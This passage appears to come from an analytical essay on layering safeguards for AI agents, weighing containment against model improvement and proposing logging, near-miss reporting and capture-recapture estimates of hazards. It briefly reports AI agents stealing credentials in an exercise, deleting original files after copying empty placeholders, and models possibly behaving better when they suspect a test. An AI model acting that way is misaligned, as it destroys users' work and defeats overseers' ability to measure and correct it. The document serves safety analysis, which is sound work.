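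Limited capability may not provide protection for much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much fuller access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A developer who relies on a model being too weak to do serious harm may not find out promptly when that changes.

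### Containment first, model first, or independent layers

The reasons for putting containment first are mostly practical. A deployer can narrow a credential within hours but cannot retrain the model. Containment also works regardless of why the agent went wrong, which matters when the model cannot tell that anything is wrong, as in Anthropic's credential-theft exercise. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, no harm occurred when an ideal user confirmed each action. If many deployments lack basic controls, the second example suggests that adding them would prevent more harm than almost anything else.

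It is weakest in incidents where no practical rule can distinguish the harmful action from the necessary one, as when Claude Cowork copied empty placeholders and deleted the originals.

That kind of incident is the best argument for prioritising work on the model. Most of the real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue involved no attacker, and better judgement helps with hazards that nobody foresaw and wrote a rule for. In the rebuilt incidents, the best of the five models did harm about half as often as the worst, which suggests that models can improve a good deal.

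However, a developer may not know how good its model's judgement is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March when reviewing the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured miss rate is too low. In the first example, a model that missed 5% in tests and 20% in real use would cause 400 incidents instead of the 100 expected from its test results.

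This uncertainty is the main reason to favour several independent layers. A planner who knew every miss rate and the effort needed to lower it could simply choose the reductions that take the least effort. Without that knowledge, the planner risks relying on a layer that has stopped working without anyone noticing. So and colleagues' experiment with written safeguards showed how easily redundancy can hide such a loss.

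Layers are independent only if they fail on different cases. A second classifier that reads the same text with a similar model adds much less protection than its test results suggest, while a spending cap adds protection even if the model and the classifier are both wrong about the situation. The Forum similarly suggests that developers may want to add classifiers to fixed limits, because the limits alone may not balance security with usefulness.

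Each layer also needs maintenance and can interrupt legitimate work. Spreading money evenly across all five would be a poor way to follow this advice. A deployer that hasn't limited its agent's credentials should do so before buying a second filter, while a developer whose customers already contain their agents well has more to gain from improving the model.

### The data that would settle it

Most of the missing numbers exist somewhere in companies' logs, or could be collected at modest cost:

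| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions that reached each layer, and how many it stopped | Miss rates |
| Which controls ordinary deployments have switched on | Whether extending a control would prevent more harm than improving it |
| Ordinary actions that each control blocked | Lost usefulness |
| Cost of each improvement, with miss rates before and after | The cheapest reduction |
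| Losses per incident, including those of outsiders | How much to spend, and who should pay |

OpenAI's snapshot of its automated reviewer for Codex resembles the first row. The snapshot doesn't include a miss rate, because it doesn't show how many of the allowed actions were harmful or whether the 7 refused actions were harmful. To find out, somebody would have to examine a random sample of the allowed actions.

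Ordinary logs also don't show whether the sandbox would have stopped an action that a classifier blocked, because the action never reached the sandbox. Engineers could find out by having every layer evaluate every proposed action, while only the usual layers enforce their decisions. For the sandbox and network rules, this would mean running the blocked action in a disposable copy of the environment. The results would show directly how often two layers fail on the same action.

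Parallel verdicts could also help to estimate N. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then catching a second batch and counting how many are already marked. Similarly, if one monitor finds 300 hazardous situations, another finds 200, and 120 are on both lists, the estimated total is 300 × 200 / 120 = 500. This works only if the monitors find situations independently. If both tend to notice the same obvious cases, the estimate will be too low. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate records but decline to use them to estimate how many incidents nobody disclosed, because their sources were not random samples.

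Near misses should be recorded separately. In aviation, NASA has collected them since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report hazards voluntarily, NASA removes their names, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. People tend to report more mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. An AI equivalent could collect cases like the report that Claude Code almost published, or the alert about a message board that OpenAI's staff initially set aside.

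Voluntary reports would not supply the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its reports cannot establish how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. Such reports are good for discovering how things go wrong. For rates, aviation relies on other records, such as the number of flights and hours flown. The counterpart for agents would be automatic logs of tasks and actions. These logs can contain much private material, and the Forum lists monitoring that protects users' privacy among the unsolved problems.

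Regular tests of each layer would reveal failures that incidents and near misses do not. According to the post on ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of the classifiers it uses to protect against chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. An analyst counting incidents during those months would have had no reason to suspect the gap.
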